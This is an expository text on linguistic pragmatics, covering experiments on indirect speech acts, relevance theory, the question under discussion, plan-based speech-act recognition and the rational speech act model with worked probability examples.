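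Searle did not suppose that hearers consciously go through his ten steps. But if the steps describe mental processing, a hearer works out the literal meaning, finds it inadequate, and only then looks for another. Indirect speech acts should then always take longer to understand than direct ones. Morgan's account predicts a delay for hints and for replies like Barb's, but little or none for "Can you...?"

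Herbert Clark's early study *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979) examined replies instead of timing. Callers telephoned local merchants and asked questions such as "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" Some merchants gave only the time. Others said something like "Yes, we close at six", which answers the literal question with "yes" and then gives the time.

Their answers also depended on what the caller probably wanted. If she asked whether a business took American Express, "yes" was normally enough. If she asked whether it took credit cards, the person answering was more likely to name some, since she presumably wanted to know whether hers was accepted. Clark concluded that listeners can understand both the literal and the indirect meaning, and use the wording and the speaker's probable goals to decide which needs a response.

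The merchant's "yes" is fairly good evidence that he noticed the literal question, although he might also say it just to agree to the request. It doesn't show that he understood the question before he understood the request, because he spoke only after understanding both. A merchant who just said "Six" may have noticed the literal meaning and seen no need to answer it. Clark's calls therefore count against the idea that people ignore the literal meaning of a customary request, but they don't show which meaning people understand first.

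The psychologist Raymond Gibbs tested whether people work out the literal meaning of an indirect request before the intended one. In *Contextual Effects in Understanding Indirect Requests* (1979), he measured how quickly people understood sentences such as "Must you open the window?", which can be a request to leave the window shut or a real question. Without context, people took longer to understand the requests than the literal questions. When the sentences came at the end of short stories that made the speaker's purpose clear, people understood the requests as quickly as the literal questions.

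Equal times could still mean that readers worked out both meanings at once. Gibbs (1983) addressed this in *Do People Always Process the Literal Meanings of Indirect Requests?* His participants read stories ending in sentences such as "Can't you be friendly?" and then judged whether strings of words were proper sentences. After reading the question as a request, they were quicker to recognise a paraphrase of the request as a sentence, but not a paraphrase of the literal question. This suggests that they had not worked out the literal meaning, or at least had not kept it in mind.

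These experiments are strong evidence that readers do not have to work out the literal meaning first, but only for the sort of sentence that Gibbs used. English speakers often make requests with "Can't you...?" and "Must you...?", so Gibbs's readers could use Morgan's shortcut. The requests may also have seemed quick only because the literal questions were slow to understand, since people rarely ask "Can't you be friendly?" to find out whether someone is unable to be friendly.

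The psychologist Thomas Holtgraves compared customary requests with hints in *Communication in Context* (1994), varying whether the speaker outranked the listener. Rank made little difference to customary requests, which readers recognised from the wording, but it helped with hints. Readers more easily took a remark about an unpleasant state of affairs as a request when it came from a boss than from an equal. Context can therefore speed up the understanding of hints too, by making it clearer what the speaker probably wants. In a customary request, the wording already largely conveys this.

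In *Interpreting Indirect Replies* (1998), Holtgraves studied replies that have no customary link with what they convey. In one example, a character asks what another thought of his class presentation and is told that it is hard to give a good presentation. Readers tended to take this as a polite way to avoid saying the presentation was bad. They understood the reply more easily when they knew the presentation had gone badly than when they knew it had gone well and there was no bad news to soften. Holtgraves argued that such replies, unlike customary requests, require the listener to notice that the literal answer is inadequate and to look for a reason.

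Boux and Pulvermüller (2023), in *Does the right temporo-parietal junction play a role in processing indirect speech acts?*, report that behavioural studies have consistently found indirect speech acts slower to understand, even when the words are the same. However, most of these studies also changed the type of act. "It is hot here" is a comment on the weather when shown with a picture of a desert, but a request to open a window when shown with a picture of a closed room. A delay in the second case could come from the indirectness or from the extra work of dealing with a request.

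Boux and Pulvermüller therefore wrote 70 pairs of exchanges in which the same reply answers one question directly and another indirectly, but is a statement both times. For example, "She is vegetarian" answers "Does Megan eat meat?" directly and "Is Megan coming to the steakhouse?" indirectly. In another 62 pairs, the indirect reply accepts or rejects an offer. "I am having a soup" answers "Are you eating something?" directly, but accepts a spoon when it follows "Do you want a spoon?" The 27 native English speakers in the final sample saw each question for two seconds and then pressed a key as fast as they could to show whether the reply meant yes or no.

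The indirect replies took longer. In a session with only sham brain stimulation, response times estimated from a statistical model were about 1.26 seconds for direct replies and 1.33 seconds for indirect ones. The difference of roughly 70 milliseconds is a little more than the time added by one extra word in the reply. It did not differ reliably between the two sets of pairs, so the type of act does not account for it. Accuracy was about the same for both kinds of reply, which suggests that people needed more time for the indirect ones but did not find them hard.

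This result doesn't contradict Gibbs. His readers saw familiar request forms after stories that had prepared them for a request, whereas these participants saw novel replies after a single question. The task also required them to turn every reply into a yes or no, which ordinary listeners may not always do. The delay fits Searle's account, in which the hearer notices that the answer is missing and then looks for it. It also fits a listener who doesn't settle on the literal meaning first but needs more time to take into account that vegetarians don't usually go to steakhouses.

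## How relevance, questions and plans narrow the possible meanings

Whatever listeners do in the extra seventy milliseconds they take to understand an indirect reply, they settle on one of many messages that would make the reply cooperative. When Barb answers "I have to work", she could mean that she will be late, that she can't say yet, or that she isn't going. Neither Grice's pattern nor Searle's ten steps is a general method for choosing among these.

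In Wilson and Sperber's account, listeners look for the easiest interpretation that is relevant enough. Semanticists who study questions consider which question the utterance is meant to answer. Computer scientists in the 1970s had to write the listener's method as a program, and their programs worked out what the speaker was trying to achieve.

### Effects and effort

Wilson and Sperber kept Grice's idea that an utterance raises expectations which guide the hearer, but they dropped the Cooperative Principle and the maxims. Their *relevance theory* starts from the observation that people take in far more than they can think about, so they need some way of picking out what deserves thought. An input is *relevant* to someone, in the technical sense, when it combines with what he already has in mind to give conclusions worth having, which Wilson and Sperber call *positive cognitive effects*.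 For example, a man on a platform sees his train arrive, looks at his watch, remembers the timetable and concludes that the train is late. He could not have concluded this from the sight of the train or the timetable alone. He may also become surer that the service is getting worse, or give up his plan to shop on the way to work, and these are positive cognitive effects too.

Other things being equal, an input is more relevant the more effects it has and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Suppose Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, rings her host to ask what is on the menu. He could truthfully say "We are serving meat", "We are serving chicken", or "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46". The second answer is more relevant to Mary than the first because she can conclude everything from it that she could from the first, and more. The third is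 logically equivalent to the second, since 7² − 3 is 46, but it is less relevant because she would have to do the sum to learn that chicken is on the menu.

A speaker openly asks for attention, which gives her audience reason to presume that what she says is worth attending to. Wilson and Sperber call this the presumption of *optimal relevance*. The hearer presumes that the utterance is relevant enough to be worth the effort of understanding it, and that it is the most relevant one the speaker is able and willing to produce. This expectation holds even for liars, who also want people to listen. Including "willing" lets the theory cover a case that Wilson and Sperber think Grice's cannot. In Grice's framework, a speaker who gives too little information can implicate that she is unable to give more, but not that she is unwilling, because an unwilling speaker is no longer cooperating. In relevance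 theory, she can communicate either.

The hearer's procedure follows from the presumption. He considers readings in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that satisfies his expectations, or gives up. Stopping there is reasonable because a speaker who wants to be understood has good reason to choose her words so that the reading she intends is the first satisfactory one. If she left two equally good readings open, the hearer would have the extra work of choosing between them, and her utterance would be harder to understand than it needed to be.

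In an example from Wilson and Sperber, Peter asks Mary whether John has paid back the money he owed her. She replies, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." On its own, the second sentence could mean that some male person forgot to go to a financial institution or to the side of a river. But Peter has just learned that John hasn't paid, and he expects Mary to explain why. The word "bank" quickly brings to mind that people who forget to go to the bank may not have the money to pay their debts. Mary has not said this. It is an *implicated premise*, an assumption that the speaker intends the hearer to supply. It helps explain the unpaid debt only if "he" is John and the bank is a financial institution, so Peter reads the sentence that way. He can then draw the *implicated conclusion* that John couldn't repay Mary because he forgot to go to the bank. Since this gives him the explanation he expected,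 he looks for no further meaning.

Peter doesn't go through these stages in a fixed order. He expects a certain sort of conclusion, and he uses that expectation to choose the sense of "bank" and the premise that leads to it. He adjusts the meanings of the words for the same purpose. "Bank" has to mean one that John uses, since forgetting to visit the World Bank would explain nothing, but it can include a cash machine. "Go to the bank" has to mean going there to withdraw money in the ordinary way, not to rob it.

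Hearers can even learn new facts through this backward reasoning. In *Outline of Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber give an exchange in which Peter asks whether George is a good sailor and Mary replies that *all* the English are good sailors. Her reply answers the question only if George is English, so Peter infers that he is, even if he didn't already know where George comes from. Similarly, if Barb had told Alan "Paul has cats", he might have learned of her allergy and her refusal at once.

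Listeners do not always arrive at one definite message. Peter may also conclude that John will probably pay the next time he goes to the bank. Mary has encouraged some conclusion of that sort, but Peter is partly responsible for settling on this one. Wilson and Sperber call it a *weak* implicature. The explanation of why John hasn't paid is a *strong* one, because Mary's remark doesn't work as a reply without it. A metaphor such as "John has a square mind" may have only weak implicatures. The speaker may be suggesting that John is rigid, hard to persuade, or a man of principle, and the hearer only needs to reach some conclusion of that kind. It is sensible to treat remarks like Grice's "hasn't been to prison yet" the same way, since they probably have no single correct message.

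The procedure also predicts a particular kind of misunderstanding. Suppose Alan knows that Paul has hired Barb to tend bar but doesn't think of it. He thinks first of the usual conflict between jobs and parties, which gives him an answer, so he stops there and gets it wrong. A listener who weighed every possible reading before choosing would be less likely to make this mistake.

### Whether the theory is circular

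A common objection to relevance theory is that nobody measures effects and effort independently of the readings they are supposed to explain. When Peter takes "bank" to mean the financial kind, a relevance theorist can say that this reading took the least effort and had enough effects. If he had thought of a river, she could have said the same about that reading, so the theory does not predict which one he will choose.

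Wilson and Sperber answer that their notion of relevance is comparative, not quantitative. Researchers might be able to count some aspects of it, such as processing time or the number of implications, but probably not others, such as how strong an implication is or how closely someone is paying attention. They add that people judge weight and distance by feel, without units, and that effort can influence thinking even if the thinker keeps no record of it.

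This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a number, but it does not deal with the circularity. For that, the theory needs cases in which one side of the comparison is known in advance. The menu example is one, because two of the host's answers have the same effects and differ only in effort. An experimenter could also make one reading of an ambiguous reply easier to reach, perhaps by mentioning a relevant fact a moment earlier, and see whether more hearers then stop at that reading. The theory predicts that they will, and because this prediction could be false, the theory isn't circular in such cases.

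Comparing effects and effort doesn't settle the choice between two readings when one has more effects but also takes more effort. Alan could stop at "she isn't going", or he could go on to "she isn't going, and she would like me to stop inviting her to things". The second conclusion tells him more but takes more effort to reach. Under the stopping rule, he should stop when his expectations are satisfied, so where he stops depends on what he expected. Peter, for example, expected an explanation because of the question on his mind.

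### The question under discussion

The linguist Craige Roberts, in an account she first circulated in 1996, treats conversation as a joint attempt to answer questions. The *question under discussion* is the question, asked or implied, that participants take an utterance to address.

Semanticists often identify a question with the set of its possible answers. "Are you going to Paul's party?" has two, that Barb is going and that she isn't. On Roberts's account, a statement is relevant if, together with the common ground, it settles whether at least one of the possible answers is true. This requirement is more definite than Grice's "Be relevant". Barb's reply, "I have to work", settles nothing without the common ground. It implies that she isn't going if she and Alan both take for granted that her job is elsewhere and overlaps with the party, and that she is going if they both know that Paul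 has hired her to work at the party.

Because of the question, Alan only has to work out which of two answers Barb's job points to, rather than consider everything she might mean by mentioning it. "I'm tired of Paul" and "You should find a job too" are not among those answers. She could still mean one of them, but Alan needs some further reason to think so.

The same idea helps answer the objection that Grice's reasoning predicts too many implicatures. Barb doesn't imply that she isn't sorry to miss the party, because nobody asked how she felt about it. The question can also affect whether a listener infers "not all" from "some". Someone who asks whether all athletes smoke and hears that some do has good reason to conclude that not all do. If he had asked whether *any* athletes smoke, "some" would have answered him fully, and he would have less reason to wonder about the rest.

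Often nobody has asked a question, so the listener has to guess which one the speaker is answering. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may be answering the question of how the room feels, whether to shut the window, or whether to go somewhere else. The topic of the conversation so far gives the listener some help, and so does stress, because English speakers normally stress the part of a sentence that answers the question. "*Barb* is working on Friday" answers "Who is working on Friday?", while "Barb is working on *Friday*" answers "When is Barb working?" A person who walks in halfway through a conversation can use stress to work out what the others were talking about.

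In Roberts's account, people can also ask one question to help answer a larger one. Two people planning a party want to know who is bringing what. They may ask what Alan is bringing, then what Barb is bringing, and so on. If one of them says, while they are discussing Alan, that Paul has a cellar full of wine, she hasn't answered the question about Alan, but the other can see how her remark bears on the larger question.

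Listeners sometimes need to know why a speaker is asking a question to tell how complete an answer she wants. Benz, in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, discusses the question "Which animals have a good sense of hearing?" If someone asks this only to gain information, a proper answer names all the animals that do. A partial answer is enough only when the question serves some further goal. A visitor who asks where she can get a cup of coffee has such a goal, and one café will usually do. The merchants in Clark's telephone study also had to judge the caller's goal when she asked about credit cards.

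### From an utterance to a plan

In the 1970s, computer scientists who wanted programs to take part in conversations began to treat talking as a form of planning. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, described speech acts the way planning programs of the time described physical actions. Such a program stores the *preconditions* of each action, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and its *effects*, which hold afterwards. For example, a robot can put one block on top of another only if neither block has anything on it, and afterwards the first block is on the second. Given a goal, the program looks for an action that has the goal as an effect. If its preconditions don't hold yet, they become new goals, and the program works backwards until it reaches an action that can be performed now.

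Informing and requesting fit the same format. A speaker can inform a hearer of a fact only if she knows it, and afterwards the hearer knows it too. A successful request makes the hearer want to do what the speaker wants him to do. A person can therefore plan to say something just as she can plan to move a block.

A hearer has to do this in reverse, starting from the utterance and working out the plan behind it. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, wrote rules for doing so, each of which leads only to a plausible conclusion:

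- If someone wants to perform an action, she probably wants its effects.
- If she wants some condition to hold, she may want to see an action performed that requires it.
- If she wants to know whether something is true, she may want it to be true, or she may want it to be false.

The standard illustration is a clerk at a railway station. A patron asks, "When does the Montreal train leave?", and he replies, "3:15, at gate 7." She asked only about the time, but he can reason as follows:

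1. She is asking him to tell her when the train leaves.
2. If he tells her, she will know the time, so that is probably what she wants.
3. People need to know the time of a train in order to catch it, so she probably wants to board this one.
4. To board it, she must be at the right gate at 3:15.
5. Nothing suggests that she knows the gate, and she can't easily find it out without help.
6. So he tells her the gate as well as the time.

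In *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, Allen and Perrault call the things the patron lacks at step 5 *obstacles*. An obstacle is a goal in the speaker's plan that she can't easily achieve by herself. A helpful hearer looks for obstacles once he has worked out the plan.

The patron did not mean to ask about the gate. The clerk inferred that she needed to know it, much as Alan might notice that Barb is nervous. But the same kind of reasoning has to explain indirect requests, which speakers do mean. Allen and Perrault therefore gave each rule a second version, in which the hearer reasons about what the speaker wants him to recognise.

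A patron asks a clerk, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" and he replies, "Yes, at 3:15." Taken literally, she wants to know whether he knows the time. He can infer that she wants him to know it, then that she wants him to tell her (since he can only tell her if he knows), and finally that she wants to know it herself. If he thinks she meant him to reason this way, she has indirectly requested the departure time. If he thinks she didn't, she has asked a yes-or-no question and he is volunteering the time.

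A listener who knows the answer gives the same reply whether he takes the question literally or as a request. If he doesn't know, "no" is a complete reply to the literal yes-or-no question, but someone who can't meet a request ought to explain why. Speakers do sometimes mean the question literally, though. A parent leaving a child at the station may ask it just to check that the child knows.

Chaining also explains some requests that Searle's felicity conditions don't obviously cover, such as "Is the salt near you?", since being near the salt isn't one of his conditions on a request to pass it. In Perrault and Allen's analysis, a person must be near the salt to reach it, reaching it results in having it, and he must have it to pass it. "Does he want to pass the salt?", said about a third person, fails as a request because the answer wouldn't help the speaker get the salt. Since their rules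 apply to actions and not to wording, Perrault and Allen leave differences of phrasing to custom, as Searle did.

### Keeping the search small

The difficulty with this method is that almost every step could lead in several directions. The patron may want to know when the train leaves because she plans to catch it, but she may also be seeing off a friend, deciding whether there is time for lunch, or settling a bet. Each of these goals could serve further goals. With five plausible continuations at every step, a chain of four steps would have 625 possible endings. The rules can't eliminate any of them, because they produce only plausible conclusions.

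Perrault and Allen limited the search by running it from both ends. The clerk knows that most people who come to an information booth want to board a train or meet one. He can plan backwards from those goals while reasoning forwards from the question, and look for a place where the two chains meet. With the same five continuations at every step, searching two steps from each end gives 25 possibilities in each direction, or 50 in total, compared with 625 for searching four steps from one end.

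The program also scores each partial plan and extends the most promising one first. A plan loses points if it depends on something that is false or on an action that someone can't perform. It also loses points if its effects already hold or if the person doesn't want them. When one point in a chain leads to several conclusions that can't all be true, the program divides its score among them.

The rule that a plan loses points if its effects already hold is important for recognising indirect requests. Suppose the speaker asks "Do you have the salt?" when both people can see that the hearer has it. She already knows the answer, so the plan of asking in order to find out loses points, and the plan of getting him to pass the salt scores higher. In Searle's account, the hearer has to reject the literal reading before he looks for another, whereas here the literal reading only has to score lower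 than the request.

The program simulated a clerk at a railway station information booth. It took simple English sentences and returned the speech acts it recognised, and it could handle all the examples in Perrault and Allen's paper. The procedure is therefore explicit enough to run, but the setting is an easy test because the conversations are short and the patrons have few goals. Perrault and Allen wanted to characterise which speech acts an ideal speaker can perform with which utterances, and did not present the procedure as a description of the mental processes people use.

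Alan doesn't have a booth to tell him what people usually want, but his own question gives him two goals to work back from, learning that Barb is going or learning that she isn't. Going to a party requires a free evening. Reasoning forwards from Barb's remark, he finds that a person with a shift doesn't have one, and this meets the chain that leads back from "she isn't going". In the bartender case, doing her job requires being at the party, so the chains meet at "she is going". The question under discussion therefore helps plan recognition by limiting where the search can end, and preconditions connect the remark to one of those endings.

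### Answers that go beyond "no"

A person who answers a question is also a listener, since he has to interpret it first. If he reasons about the questioner's goal, as the station clerk does, the extra information in his answer should show it. Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, tested this with questions whose literal answer was a simple "no". In one scenario, the participant is a bartender in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?"

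In the first experiment, 158 people (after exclusions) each read four scenarios of this kind and typed whatever reply they liked. Each scenario listed an alternative that the researchers judged best for the questioner (the iced coffee), a similar but less useful one (the soda) and an unrelated one (the Chardonnay). Separate pilot participants rated how much the questioner would like each alternative, and their ratings matched these judgements. Scenarios came in pairs, with the best alternative in one being the unrelated one in the other, so people couldn't produce the expected pattern just by favouring popular products.

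The most common kind of reply offered only the best alternative, such as "I'm sorry, we don't have iced tea, but we have iced coffee." According to the researchers' statistical model, such replies were nearly three times as common as those that mentioned the soda, with or without the coffee. They were between four and five times as common as those that offered nothing, and about five times as common as those that listed everything. Hardly anyone suggested the Chardonnay alone.

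A bartender might also offer iced coffee in place of iced tea just because it is the most similar drink he has, without thinking about what the customer wants it for. The second experiment, with 119 people, separated similarity from usefulness. It used 12 scenarios, each in two versions that had the same list of alternatives but gave the questioner different purposes. In a made-up example, someone who asks for a blanket might be best off with a sleeping bag if she is staying the night, but with a coat if she is about to sit in the garden. The lists also included the item most similar to the one requested, whatever the purpose.

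People changed their suggestions to suit the purpose. A third of the replies offered only the best alternative for the situation, and another third offered a less suitable one or some combination of the plausible ones. Only 10% offered the item that was most similar overall, 3% listed everything, and 8% offered nothing. Both versions of a scenario had the same alternatives, so similarity to the requested item can't explain why people recommended different ones in each.

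The instructions told participants to be helpful, so the experiments may overstate how often a real bartender would go beyond "no". This is less of a problem for the main result, which concerns *which* alternative people mentioned. The scenarios in the second experiment described the questioner's situation, whereas participants in the first had to guess the goal mostly from the question. Neither experiment shows that people work out a plan step by step, and a bartender who has served many thirsty customers may know what to suggest without doing so. Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave the scenarios to GPT-3, an early language model (an AI system trained to predict text), which tended to list every option unless its prompt included an example of a good answer.

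The replies differ from the station clerk's because the gate number either removes an obstacle to catching the train or it doesn't, whereas soda would also have given the customer something cold to drink. Yet people preferred to mention the iced coffee, and often mentioned nothing else. To explain that, an account of the answerer's reasoning has to include how well each option would serve the questioner and how likely she is to want it. Formal models that include the speaker's goal express both as numbers.

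## A probabilistic model of speaker and listener

The best known of these models is the *rational speech act model*, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In this model, a listener reasons about a speaker who chooses words with a listener in mind. The speaker imagines a listener who takes words literally, which avoids the circularity that would arise if the imagined listener were also reasoning about a speaker. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the model as three equations, for the literal listener, the speaker, and the listener who reasons about the speaker.

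### The three equations

The *literal listener*, L₀, knows what words mean and believes what he hears:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

*s* is a possible state of the world, such as Barb not going to the party, and *u* is an utterance. L₀(s | u) is the probability the literal listener gives to *s* after hearing *u*. P(s) is the *prior*, or how likely he thought *s* was before hearing *u*. ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing the right-hand side for each state by its total over all states gives the probabilities. The literal listener therefore rules out the states in which the utterance is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others the same.

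The *speaker*, S₁, knows the true state and wants the literal listener to believe it:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

S₁(u | s) is the probability that the speaker chooses utterance *u* when the state is *s*. log L₀(s | u) is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener assigns to the true state, so it is higher for utterances that would make him more confident of that state. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, for example its length. The *utility* of the utterance is log L₀(s | u) − C(u). The exponential function, exp, turns utilities into positive numbers, so that better utterances are more likely but the speaker doesn't always choose the best one. The number α sets how strongly she prefers better utterances. If α is close to 0, she picks almost at random among the true ones, and if it is very large, she nearly always picks the best. When α is 1 and all costs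 are zero, exp and log cancel out, and she chooses each utterance in proportion to L₀(s | u).

The *pragmatic listener*, L₁, works backwards from the speaker's choice:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

The listener uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. For each state, the listener multiplies how likely it was beforehand by how likely the speaker would be to use these words if it were true.

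### "Some" and "all"

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that all athletes smoke and that some but not all do. The speaker can say "some" or "all", α is 1, and saying either word takes no effort. A literal listener who hears "all" is certain that all athletes smoke. If he hears "some", he gives each state a probability of 0.5, since "some" is literally true in both.

If all athletes smoke, the speaker is therefore twice as likely to say "all" as "some", so she says "some" one time in three. If only some smoke, "all" would be false, and she always says "some". The pragmatic listener who hears "some" compares 0.5 × 1 for "not all" with 0.5 × ⅓ for "all". The first is three times as large, so he gives "not all" a probability of 0.75. If α were 2, the speaker would favor the more informative word more strongly, and the probability would be 0.83.

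The listener still thinks there is some chance that all athletes smoke, which fits the fact that a speaker can cancel the implicature. The model also shows how Grice's maxims could produce the implicature. Scontras and colleagues rewrite the speaker's equation as the product of three factors, each corresponding to a maxim: whether the utterance is true (quality), how many states it rules out (quantity), and how economical it is (manner). No factor corresponds to relation, the maxim that Barb's reply mostly depends on.

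### Barb's reply in numbers

The same reasoning applies to Barb's reply if we express Alan's background knowledge as probabilities, using invented numbers. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Barb has to work on the evening of the party, a 0.1 chance that she will go if she works, and a 0.6 chance that she will go if she doesn't. Before she replies, the probability that she isn't going is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. She can say "yes", "no" or "I have to work".

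A literal listener who hears "I have to work" rules out the states in which the speaker has the evening off. Based on what he believes she does when she works, he now gives "not going" a probability of 0.90. He hasn't considered why she mentioned her job, and he would have reached the same figure if he had seen her name on a rota.

Alan can go further by assuming that Barb wants to answer his question. The model can include this by scoring each reply only by the probability that the literal listener gives to the correct answer, going or not going. Suppose again that α is 1 and no reply has a cost. If Barb has to work and isn't going, "no" scores 1 and "I have to work" scores 0.9, so she says "I have to work" with probability 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 0.47. If she has to work but is going, "yes" scores 1 and "I have to work" scores 0.1, so she says "I have to work" with probability 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.09.

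| State | Prior | Chance that she says "I have to work" | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, not going | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.128 |
| Working, going | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| Free, not going | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Free, going | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener divides 0.128 by the total, 0.131, and gives "not going" a probability of about 0.98.

In this example, background knowledge and the literal words raise the probability from 0.55 to 0.90. Reasoning about the speaker adds only 8 percentage points, but that cuts Alan's chance of being wrong from one in ten to about one in fifty. Scontras and colleagues propose separating the two contributions by comparing the pragmatic listener's belief with that of a listener who has the same prior but takes the words literally.

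The second step depends on knowing which question Barb is answering. Suppose she wanted to convey the whole state, including whether she is working. She would then say "I have to work" 65% of the time if she was working and not going, and 60% of the time if she was working but going. Because these rates are so close, her choice of this reply would raise Alan's probability that she is not going only from 0.90 to 0.91.

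Background knowledge can also reverse what a listener infers. If Alan knows that Paul has hired Barb to tend bar, he might give her a 0.95 chance of being at the party when she has to work. With that one change, the same equations give a probability of more than 0.99 that she is going.

The model does not explain why Barb would reply "I have to work." "No" conveys the answer perfectly and carries no penalty, so as α increases she chooses "I have to work" less often. She must have some other motive for saying it, such as wanting to give her reason.

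### Adding goals and actions

Scontras and colleagues review versions of the model in which speakers have other motives, such as politeness, or don't know the true state. An unsure speaker chooses the utterance that brings the listener's beliefs closest to her own. Mill had noticed that "some" need not suggest "not all" in that case.

*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) connects the model to relevance theory. It proposes measuring an utterance's relevance by how much it shifts the hearer's beliefs about the things the speaker meant to convey. This quantifies the comparisons that Wilson and Sperber thought people make intuitively, though it measures the effects of an utterance and not the effort of understanding it.

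Speakers often care about what the listener will do. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, imagine a friend about to step into a busy street. For a speaker who only wants to reduce the friend's uncertainty about the world, mentioning a passing cloud could be as good as mentioning an approaching car. They therefore gave the speaker a different utility:

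U(u) = Σ π(a | u) × R(a)

Here *a* is an action the listener might take, π(a | u) is the probability that he takes it after hearing *u*, and R(a) is how good the result would be. Σ sums over all the available actions. Such a speaker might say "It's chilly in here" because it makes the listener more likely to close the window.

Sumers and colleagues simulated different kinds of speaker in a game where each colour and each shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of the two. The listener chooses one of three objects, and the speaker, who knows the values, can send one message about one feature, such as that green is worth 2. The message may be false. A speaker who cared only about the listener's beliefs always told the truth, and the listener chose the best object half the time. A speaker who used the formula above told the truth only 36% of the time, but the listener chose the best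 object 74% of the time. This speaker tended to exaggerate, for instance by overstating the value of circles when a circle was the best choice. Exaggerating helped with the choice at hand, but the truthful speaker's messages would have prepared the listener slightly better for other choices. The exaggerating speaker became more truthful when made to consider more of the choices the listener might face later.

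These simulations show how speakers with such goals would behave, but they don't show how people actually behave. Sumers, Ho and colleagues later developed the idea in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*. They argue that the long dispute over Grice's maxims of truthfulness and relevance stems from modellers' split between beliefs and actions.

The merchants in Clark's research also took the caller's next action into account. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* describes a case in which callers asked liquor stores whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. Employees were more likely to give the price if the caller had first said she wanted to buy some bourbon, and more likely to answer just yes or no if she had said she had $5 to spend.

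In *Relevant answers to polar questions*, Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025) modelled this kind of reasoning and applied it to the bartender who has no iced tea. The model begins with an imaginary respondent who only says yes or no. A customer with a particular goal chooses the question whose literal answer would help her most. The bartender reasons backwards from her question to her probable goal, then picks a reply by weighing how informative it is, how useful it would be for that goal, and how many items it mentions.

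The usefulness scores came from people's ratings from 0 to 100. Averaged over the scenarios, the item the customer asked for scored 96, the best alternative 57, the similar but less useful one 36 and the unrelated one 24. According to the documentation of Linglib, a software library that formalises linguistic theories, the model predicted that 62% of replies would offer only the best alternative, 22% would offer nothing and 14% would offer only the similar item. In the experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the proportions were 52%, 20% and 18%. The model predicted that less than 1% of replies would list everything, but 10% of people's replies did.

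The model fits well, but partly because the researchers tuned one parameter separately for each experiment. That parameter, the weight the bartender gives to usefulness as opposed to informativeness, was 0.96 for the café scenarios and 0.29 for the later scenarios, where the same question came up in different situations. If people balance the two in a fixed way, one value should fit both experiments.

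Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, also asked 50 people to explain why a reply like the bartender's was reasonable. Of their explanations, 43% mentioned the questioner's goals or wishes, 20% mentioned features relevant to the goal, such as being cold and non-alcoholic, and 21% mentioned only that the items were similar. This suggests that people readily think of goals, but they were explaining a reply they had already seen and may reason differently when choosing one.

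### How well the model fits listeners

Researchers have tested the basic model mostly with *reference games*. For example, a player sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, hears only the word "blue", and has to pick the object the speaker means. A literal listener cannot choose between the two blue objects. The pragmatic listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle".

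Frank and Goodman compared their model with people's judgements in such games. One group chose words for objects and another interpreted the words. A third group guessed which object a speaker was referring to with a word they did not understand, and these guesses gave the prior. The model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

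Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, point out that most of these games were poor tests of reasoning about the speaker. In about a third of them the word fitted only one object, and in another 40% reasoning could not have settled which object the speaker meant. Reasoning could single out one object in only about 17%. When Frank and Goodman left out the predictions of exactly 0% or 100%, the correlation for listeners fell to 0.87, which is still high, but they had not compared the model with a simpler one.

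Sikos and colleagues ran a larger version with 3,374 people, each of whom saw a single game. They compared the rational speech act model with a simpler one in which the listener uses only the word's literal meaning and the prior. The rational speech act model's predictions for listeners correlated at 0.87 with people's choices, but the simpler model did at least as well. Speakers behaved much more as the theory predicts, choosing the more informative word 97% of the time when it named a shape and 89% when it named a colour.

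The two models are hard to tell apart because they often predict much the same choice. If a listener expects the speaker to be more than one and a half times as likely to mention the blue circle as the blue square, the pragmatic listener also picks the circle on hearing "blue". Barb's reply would be a poor test for the same reason, since a listener who stops at 0.90 and one who goes on to 0.98 would both say she isn't going. People also have little reason to think about the speaker when they get a single word from a stranger on a website. Averages may also hide differences between players. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* examines these differences partly by asking people to explain their choices.

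### Where the alternatives come from

The model's main weakness is that its results depend on which possible utterances and meanings the modeller lists beforehand. Suppose the speaker in the smoking example could also say "some but not all", with no penalty for the longer phrase. When some but not all athletes smoke, she would now say "some" one time in three, as often as when all of them smoke. Hearing "some" would then not help the listener tell the two states apart, and the probability of "not all" would fall from 0.75 back to 0.5. A modeller can restore the inference by penalising the longer phrase, but its strength then depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty halves the phrase's appeal, for example, the probability is 0.6. This problem is close to the objection that Grice's reasoning yields implicatures that don't exist, since a modeller who lists "several" as an alternative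 to "some" may also get "not several".

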